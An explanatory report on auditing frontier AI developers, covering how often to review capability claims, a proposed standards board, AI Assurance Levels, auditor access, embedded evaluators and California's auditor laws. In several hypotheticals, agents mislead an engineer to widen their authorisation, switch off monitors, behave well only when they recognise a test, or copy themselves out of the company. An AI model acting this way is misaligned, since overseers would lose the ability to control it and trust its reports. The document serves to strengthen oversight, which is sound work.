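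An agent could give an engineer a misleading reason to widen its authorisation, so that its later actions would not count as breaches. The auditor could sample 100 authorisation changes that agents had asked for and check whether the stated reasons were true. A developer could also write authorisations so broad that agents never exceed them. The auditor can detect this by comparing the permissions granted with those in use. If agents have 400 permissions and use 40, the list is probably too long. The criterion would still miss an agent that does its authorised task badly, so that risk needs a separate criterion.

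### Working out how often to review

The 90 days in the drafted criterion came from an estimate of how fast models improve. If METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, doubles at a steady rate, the growth between two audits is:

growth = 2^(time between audits ÷ doubling time)

If the length of tasks that the newest AI models can handle doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly audits and about 1.7-fold between quarterly ones. METR gives three doubling times, depending on the starting year.

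| Doubling time | Growth in a quarter | Growth in half a year | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, models since 2024) | 2.0-fold | 4.1-fold | 17-fold |
| 4 months (round figure) | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 131 days (METR, models since 2023) | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 196 days (METR, models since 2019) | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |

Reports also take time to write. With a delay of about four months, as for METR's November review, someone who reads a yearly report just before the next one comes out relies on evidence about 16 months old. At a doubling time of four months, that is roughly a 16-fold change. With quarterly reports and the same delay, the evidence is up to about seven months old and the change is up to about 3.4-fold. Cutting the delay by two months would help as much as moving from quarterly to monthly reports.

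The same formula gives the time horizon at which an alarm must go off. If a company considers a 40-hour horizon dangerous, and the horizon doubles every four months, the alarm must go off at 5 hours with yearly tests, or at about 24 hours with quarterly tests. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, was already 320 minutes, which would have set off the 5-hour alarm. The 24-hour alarm is beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably, so a company that wants to rely on quarterly tests would first need a better test.

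These results are no more certain than the time horizons behind them, which METR qualifies with many caveats. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a wider spread than half a year of growth would produce in most rows of the table. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Changing the set of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, which made progress look faster. METR says that its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that models do worse on messier work. It does not test every important model, so its chart is an incomplete record of the most capable ones.

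The trend may not last either. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, takes up a large share of computing budgets. METR's later estimate of a recent speed-up suggests the opposite. A framework should therefore set a rule for scheduling reviews instead of a fixed number of days. One workable rule is to review capability claims at least once per doubling time and re-estimate the doubling time twice a year.

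Task length is only a proxy for risk. It measures difficulty, not how long an agent can run unsupervised or whether it tends to exceed its permissions. An agent that gains access to a payment system immediately becomes more dangerous, even if its time horizon stays the same. A more capable model under better monitoring may be safer than the one it replaces. The drafted criterion can therefore expire when permissions change as well as on a set date.

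Some claims also go out of date faster than others. Brundage and colleagues propose assessing slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring the behaviour of live systems automatically and continuously. On this view, the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are frequent enough to check whether the safety team has real authority, but too infrequent to check claims about what a model can do.

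Because of cost and time, a quarterly review would also have to be limited to the claims most likely to have changed. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at their second level of assurance, which lasts several months, might cost $1 million or more. At that price, four full audits a year would cost at least $4 million, and they might overlap.

### A standards board and its models

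Somebody has to decide when to replace the 30,000 runs or tighten the 90 days. If the developer decides, it will be tempted to change a figure when it becomes inconvenient. Drawing on bodies and practices in other fields, Manheim and colleagues propose an independent AI audit standards board to make these decisions and keep revising the rules for auditors. The board would include developers, auditors, regulators and the people that AI systems affect.

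| Field | Existing practice | What an AI board could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | US regulators ask airline staff how they see their employer's safety culture | Surveys of a developer's staff as audit evidence |
| Accounting | The US Financial Accounting Standards Board issues guidance when new kinds of transaction raise questions | Quick interpretations between full revisions |
| Medicines | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects manufacturers regularly and publishes the results | Published findings, with most effort on the highest risks |

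In the accounting model, the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules for companies' accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal, oversees the firms that audit those accounts. Manheim and colleagues leave open whether the AI board should only publish standards or also accredit auditors, run some tests itself and collect audit results. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards, salaries above government levels, and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could check an auditor's work by having a second auditor repeat the audit with the same access.

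After the July attack, such a board could have issued a one-page interpretation within weeks, stating that an audit of agents must include the networks where the developer tests them. The general principle that a developer must be able to show what its agents did outside their authorisation would not have changed. Manheim and colleagues prefer standards based on such principles, partly because a company that only has to satisfy a narrow rule has no reason to do better. They accept that auditors also need rules and minimum standards, which the board can change more often than the principles.

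Some groups besides the researchers who favour a board also want a common standard. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) describes an explosion in AI auditing without a consistent standard to guide it, and has produced its own global framework. But each new framework adds to the number a company can choose from. Manheim and colleagues point out that no group has the authority to decide when an obsolete proposal should be ignored. A board could do that as well as write new proposals.

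### Objections to a board

The most serious objection is *capture*, meaning that the industry ends up controlling the body that should constrain it. Most people who understand frontier models work for the developers or hope to, and the developers can afford to send staff to every meeting. Manheim and colleagues cite the FDA itself as a warning, and concede that a board alone would not solve the problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest safeguards, including significant board representation from outside the AI and auditing industries, several sources of funding, public rules on conflicts of interest, and having more than one government help appoint and remove members. These would probably reduce the industry's influence without ending it. The better reply is that frontier developers now write most of their own criteria, whereas even a board that the industry heavily influenced would have to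 argue about the criteria in front of other people.

*Slowness* is harder to answer because Manheim and colleagues want the board both to react quickly and to involve everyone with a stake, and each additional participant makes agreement slower. They give the example of the US standards agency NIST, which routinely updates its cryptography standards but could not keep pace with new digital securities. Brundage and colleagues admit that a body with real enforcement powers may take time to build because it needs new laws. Until then, they expect pressure from customers, investors and insurers to fill the gap.

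The board could reduce the conflict by issuing temporary interpretations within 30 days, which would lapse after a year unless a full consultation confirmed them. Affected people would then have a say before any rule became permanent, though not before a temporary one took effect.

The third danger is *false confidence*. An official board could make a weak audit look strong. Companies in other industries have used audits mainly to protect their reputations, and Manheim and colleagues give the examples of modern slavery in chocolate production and safety in mining. An AI company could likewise pass every approved test while a risk that nobody had written down went unexamined. Requiring reports to list untested risks and the conditions under which each result expires would help careful readers, but it would do less for a customer who sees only a logo. The board could better protect that customer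 by forbidding companies to advertise lapsed results and publishing the names of those that do.

Finally, a board concerned with risks that have not appeared may draw attention away from present harms. The people most interested in joining it will probably include many who work on frontier models, and the harm to a rejected job applicant is more immediate than the risk that an agent might one day escape. Manheim and colleagues reply that a board should cover both. They call ethical issues "still often ignored" and propose separate standards for audits of particular applications, such as medical or legal tools. But their proposal gives the board no incentive to cover present harms.

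The board's first programme of work could supply one. New York's auditors still lack rules on which records to use, when a difference between groups is statistically significant, and whether to pool data from employers with different jobs. Settling those questions requires a decision that many auditors would accept, not a forecast of future models. It would help people whom employers already assess with software, and show whether the board could agree on a measurement rule before it had to write one for a capability that nobody has seen.

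## Auditor access, depth and independence

Even if a framework covers every risk, an audit gives little assurance when the auditor cannot see the records needed to check the criteria. Suppose a framework has a criterion for each of the 24 MIT subdomains. A developer gives its auditor a chatbot account for three weeks and signs statements about everything the auditor cannot check through the account: that the filters run for every customer, that no riskier version is in use, and that staff reported no serious incidents. The auditor can mark all the criteria as met, but many of those marks rest only on the developer's word.

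In practice, most outside evaluators of frontier models had the same access as ordinary users when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025. The rest generally worked under confidential contracts, and developers sometimes did not say who they were.

### What each kind of access reveals

If a developer claims that its coding agent does not try to get around monitoring, an auditor could learn different things about that claim from each of four kinds of access.

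| Access | What the auditor gets | What they could find | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | An account that sends requests and returns answers | An attempt to switch off a monitor during the auditor's own test tasks | An agent that behaves well because it recognises the test |
| Partial internals ("grey-box") | The model's written reasoning, the probabilities behind its answers, versions without safeguards, some logs | Reasoning that mentions the test; behaviour that a filter normally blocks | The cause of the behaviour in training |
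| Full internals ("white-box") | The training data, the design of the model and its weights, the numbers it learned in training | A training task that rewarded the agent for evading a check; abilities that appear only after further training | Anything that people at the company did or decided |
| Company records and staff | Incident reports, decision logs, board minutes, interviews | Engineers who switched monitoring off for a weekend to meet a deadline | A tendency of the model that nobody at the company has noticed |

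Auditors can get increasingly deep access to a model, but company records and staff provide a separate kind of evidence. Even with the full weights, an auditor would not learn what the company's engineers did.

In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand.

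Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. A leak could give a competitor trade secrets or a criminal the model itself. Other industries handle this with controlled access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on devices it monitors, or that only a few members of the team see the most sensitive files. The non-profit OpenMined has tried out software that lets evaluators run tests in a sealed environment, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. Its trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

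Auditors also need protection, starting with test questions that the developer cannot see. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that combine access, time and method. The table summarizes the levels. The dates are their estimates from January 2026, and the last two dates assumed large investments soon afterwards.

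| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Requests to several versions of one system, its written reasoning, a few internal documents, signed statements | Private tests for dangerous capabilities, some red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Already in use |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial internals of the main systems, sampled logs, safety cases, past incidents, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own evaluations, extensive red-teaming, checking that the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026 |
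| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of all models, training data, relevant internal messages, any process or decision | Continuous automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and physical sites | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, taking sample chips apart to look for tampering | Possibly late 2027 |

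By one loose estimate, an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels cost several million dollars a year.

The levels differ most in how they handle deception. Suppose a company says that its monitors read every agent session, but they read only 80%. An AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the company's signed statement. An AAL-2 auditor would check a sample of sessions from the logs. If a faulty setting caused the gap, a random sample of 20 sessions has a 99% chance of including at least one that the monitors missed (1 − 0.8^20).

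If a manager has deleted the unmonitored sessions from the logs, no sample of the logs will include them. AAL-2 auditors assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company is not deceiving them. At AAL-3, an auditor would also add up the company's use of computing power and compare it with the logs. If the agents used 10 million chip-hours last quarter and the logged sessions account for only 8 million, the company has to explain the other 2 million. At AAL-4, the auditor would consider that the manager might have altered the computing records too, and would check the hardware. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for purposes such as a safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side must assume that the other will cheat if it can.

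### How far auditors had got by December 2026

AAL-1 audits have become more common since January, largely because METR has gone on reviewing Anthropic's reports.

METR's November review of automated research at Anthropic and its summer test of OpenAI's monitoring had some features of AAL-2, but each covered one topic at one company. No published audit appears to have fit the full description of AAL-2, which includes repeating the company's evaluations, interviewing staff in several departments and confirming that customers use the model the auditor tested. The estimate of early to mid-2026 was therefore somewhat optimistic, at least for a complete audit.

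AAL-3 looks unlikely by early 2027. Auditors would need full access to every model, the authority to examine any area of concern, and payment from someone other than the audited company. No developer has announced such an arrangement.

### Choosing a level for two cases

Brundage and colleagues would have every frontier developer start at AAL-1 and the most advanced ones move up to AAL-2 soon. Beyond that, the choice depends on what a mistake would cost. A simple way to compare two levels is:

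value of the higher level = fall in the chance of missing a serious flaw × cost of the flaw

The figures below are invented. In the first case, 20 cities use an AI assistant to draft routine letters, and an employee reads each letter before it goes out. A serious flaw would cost each city about $100,000 to fix, or $2 million in total. If AAL-2 reduced the chance of missing the flaw from 10% to 5%, it would be worth $100,000 to the cities but cost at least $400,000 more than AAL-1, so AAL-1 is enough.

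In the second case, a developer's agents write the code for its next model and can reach its training servers. The developer claims that no agent could copy itself out of the company. If the claim is false, the damage might be $1 billion, so the same five-point reduction is worth $50 million. A regulator should accept no less than AAL-2. The developer also has a strong reason to believe its own claim, and perhaps to present the evidence selectively, because a delay to the next model would be expensive. The auditor should therefore use two AAL-3 methods, continuous monitoring and computing records, to check this one claim. That would be much cheaper than an AAL-3 audit of the whole company.

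The result for the agents depends on the $1 billion damage estimate, which nobody can make well. But even if the damage were a hundred times smaller, the higher level would still roughly pay for itself.

### True findings that mislead

An auditor can assess a system correctly and still give readers the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

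*The audited system may be unrepresentative.* A developer runs many models, including research versions, previews for partners, versions adapted for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit may correctly find that the main chatbot is well controlled but miss a larger risk from an internal agent. Even when auditors can test internal models, publication rules can keep the results from the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement under which Transluce, a non-profit research lab, may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models.

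Systems also change after the audit. An engineer can loosen a filter, connect a new tool or send some users to a different model without changing the model the auditor tested. If the tested model gives harmful answers to 0.5% of risky requests, and the company starts sending 10% of those requests to a cheaper model with a rate of 5%, the overall rate rises to 0.95%. That is almost twice the rate the audit measured, even though the tested model hasn't changed.

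Parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. A criminal might ask for one harmless-looking piece of a hacking program in each of five conversations, then put the pieces together. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may also carry out the same task as an agent, in small steps that each look innocent. Judging parts separately can also overstate risk, since a model with alarming abilities may be low-risk behind strong controls.

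Finally, a company may protect its product well but not its secrets. Customers may have to log in, stay within usage limits and pass through several filters, while hundreds of employees and contractors can open the storage system that holds the model's weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters, so a favourable audit of the filters no longer matters. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

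### Why auditors should examine processes and safety culture

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to look at a company's models and systems together with its computing hardware and its governance, meaning how it makes decisions and who is responsible for them.

Governance matters to auditors partly because the company produces most of the evidence they rely on. For example, a developer's policy may require seven managers to sign a checklist before a release. The auditor finds all seven signatures, but the time stamps show that four managers signed the day after the release. Engineers in two departments then say in separate interviews that this is normal. Testing the model could not have revealed this practice, and finding it should make the auditor more sceptical of every other signed document.

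Such a finding also stays useful longer than a test result, because a habit of signing afterwards will probably affect the next release too.

A company's culture is harder to audit than its models. Employees may give rehearsed answers, and a company can learn to produce perfect paperwork, as the chatbot company with the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate did. Auditors can reduce the problem by choosing whom to interview and by asking about particular events instead of attitudes. It is harder to rehearse an answer to "What happened the last time you wanted to delay a release?" than to "Do you feel able to raise concerns?"

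A lawsuit may put this sort of evidence before a court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who alleges that OpenAI has "an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. He also alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A court would need evidence of decisions and incentives to test the claim about culture.

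### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts. In the year before the collapse, Andersen earned more from Enron for consulting than for auditing, so a strict audit would have put two sources of income at risk. Brundage and colleagues conclude from cases like this that an audit firm should not depend on a few large clients or mix audits with consulting.

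It is difficult for auditors to be financially independent with so few frontier developers. Rules in other fields treat a client as a possible threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only six frontier developers, for equal fees, would get almost 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit at first. They also say that payment must never depend on the audit's result, but that this rule is not enough because the auditor may still want to be hired the next year.

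The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the risk of letting a company check its own work. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the US aviation regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Brundage and colleagues blame excessive self-certification and commercial pressure. An AI developer that hires outside auditors avoids the worst version of this problem, but it can still choose an auditor who will ask few questions. Desai adds the case of an evaluator that examines controls it helped to design.

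Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who compares AI audits to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. An evaluator's next fee would then no longer depend on a favourable report, but developers could still choose their evaluators unless the fund's managers assigned them.

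Evaluators who take no money from a developer can still depend on it for future access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assembly member who worked on the state's auditor laws, told the station that she hears evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The same concern partly explains why METR, which takes no payment, left some unflattering claims out of its review of four companies.

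Funding is worth checking in each case, because it varies so much:

- Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI, which covers the cost of computing and provides equipment and desks.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is also evaluating OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, passes on a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.
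- AVERI, the institute that Brundage founded, does not carry out audits but campaigns for them. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that it had raised $7.5 million. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, which publishes the AIUC-1 standard, and current and former employees of frontier developers below executive level.

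An insurer that relies on auditors would gain if more companies had to hire them, though the AVERI donation does not make the four levels wrong.

In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators disagreed sharply over what evaluators could publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Evaluators answered that the same information can be essential for judging a risk. Both sides are probably right about particular facts. For example, knowing how much computing power a training run used would help competitors, but it would also help outsiders judge how fast a company's models are improving.

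### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier developers. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and they would have the right to publish. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same kind of access that day. The table shows what three groups have obtained since then.

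| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November | 13 November |
| People and time | Six people; no published end date | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| May see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk teams do | Selected models, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, many transcripts, safety-case documents |
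| May not see | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages | Internal Slack messages; anything else that OpenAI declines |
| Publication | Without approval; Anthropic may require narrow redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material | Own report; OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

METR's position comes close to what Amodei described. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the arrangement is meant to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. It also says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR can challenge a redaction in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other groups are in a weaker position. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical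 and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is at the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's September pledge. Transluce, one of the programme's partners, writes that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, welcomes the choice of evaluators but sees the terms as a retreat from the pledge. OpenAI describes the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls for much less.

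The main complaint is about limited contact with staff. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. She argues that evaluators learn from employees what they are missing.

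OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can ask OpenAI for a formal statement about something they learned informally. Its safety staff describe the access as deep and aimed at the most relevant claims.

The rule on formal statements may discourage employees from telling evaluators about problems. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored monitoring alerts in August. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the alert logs. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is reasonable because informal remarks can be mistaken. But an engineer who must first go through her employer may decide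 not to speak, leaving Apollo with nothing to ask OpenAI to confirm. A confidential list of interviewees, chosen by the evaluators, would protect the engineer and still let the company correct errors before publication.

Apollo can at least describe these limits openly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the conditions of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will likewise list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Those reports are due in 2027, and the list is worth reading before the conclusions.

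Supporters of embedding evaluators argue that testing the finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it earns its reputation from this work, but the timing of the attack supports the argument.

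Critics worry that evaluators will come to like the people they evaluate. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, tells Krywko that the arrangement is a recipe for "cultural capture", and Chiodo imagines auditors enjoying the company's Friday drinks. Chiodo also wants auditors to have access to people, which makes this harder to avoid. Developers could rotate evaluators every few months, or host two groups from different organisations. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for several groups at each company, with the same access as its safety staff and full control over what they write.

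The audit setting may also affect how the model behaves. Transluce reported in August that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, and that they tend to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. The effect was small on average, according to Krywko, but an evaluator who works on a company laptop may appear to be an employee, and should repeat some tests from an ordinary customer's account.

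### California's auditor laws

Embedding is a private arrangement that either side can end. California, by contrast, has begun to regulate auditors through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings, gives the details.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with California's Government Operations Agency before they sell or conduct an audit of AI controls that a company needs for compliance with California law. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work or take a job where a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. Each report must describe its own limitations and state whether the company followed its internal safety standards.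 The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

SB 813 adds a voluntary upper tier. An auditor that demonstrates expertise in assessing AI risks can become an "independent verification organization" (IVO), and must then report every year on its methods and on any funding that bears on its independence. Companies have a reason to hire one, because if somebody sues over harm from a model, the company's audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Nobody knows yet how much weight courts will give such an audit. The incentive could also attract companies that want the cheapest audit a court will accept.

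On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for opening the register, so auditors should check the order itself. The order also requires the agency to send the governor recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether to place IVOs inside frontier developers, whether IVOs should verify the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and whether a government-verified "kill switch" is feasible.

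As Mondaq describes them, the laws specify who may audit and what goes into a report, but they do not require any company to have an audit. They also leave the company to choose and pay the auditor and to decide what the auditor sees. The Illinois law requires a yearly audit and gives the auditor a right to the necessary materials, but it is less specific about the auditor's qualifications. A developer could combine the two approaches by hiring a California IVO for its Illinois audit, though this is not required.

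Experts still disagree about whether audits should be compulsory. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to bring about deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests that are only for show. Compulsory audits of platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act give each view some support, since they produced many negative findings but mostly checked procedure on the hardest questions.

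### Accreditation and a check on the auditors

Accreditation goes further than registration because someone checks whether the auditor is competent. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI, audit methods and ethics, with special endorsements in fields such as biosecurity or the control of AI agents. People without the basic qualification could still do technical work under an accredited lead auditor. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training university researchers to enlarge the pool of auditors, because AI developers draw away many qualified people with high salaries.

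Accountants are already entering AI auditing. Desai reports that the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC now offer a joint assessment that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with the AIUC-1 tests of agents. She argues that neither technical evaluators nor accountants automatically have the skills for every part of an AI audit. Her firm sells accredited audits, but the July attack supports her point, since an accountant might not have thought to test the network and a tester might not have asked who approved it.

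Even a qualified auditor can do a poor audit, so somebody has to check finished audits. Brundage and colleagues would give this task to the oversight body described earlier. At AAL-3, the body would receive every report unredacted and could inspect the audit itself. They would also have it run a public page showing each company's lead auditor and latest conclusions, updated when something important changes.

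Others could start on part of this work before such a body exists. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers, investors, insurers and philanthropists pay for a watchdog to examine published reports. It would check, among other things, whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Readers could trust each of two teams more if they agreed on 19 of 20 criteria for the same developer. Agreement on only 12 would mean that the criteria or the auditors needed improvement.

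The watchdog could not judge redactions, because it would see only the published text. OpenAI will give Transluce's full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can compare it with the public version. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but not of OpenAI. An outside body with both versions could say whether the company had removed only its trade secrets.
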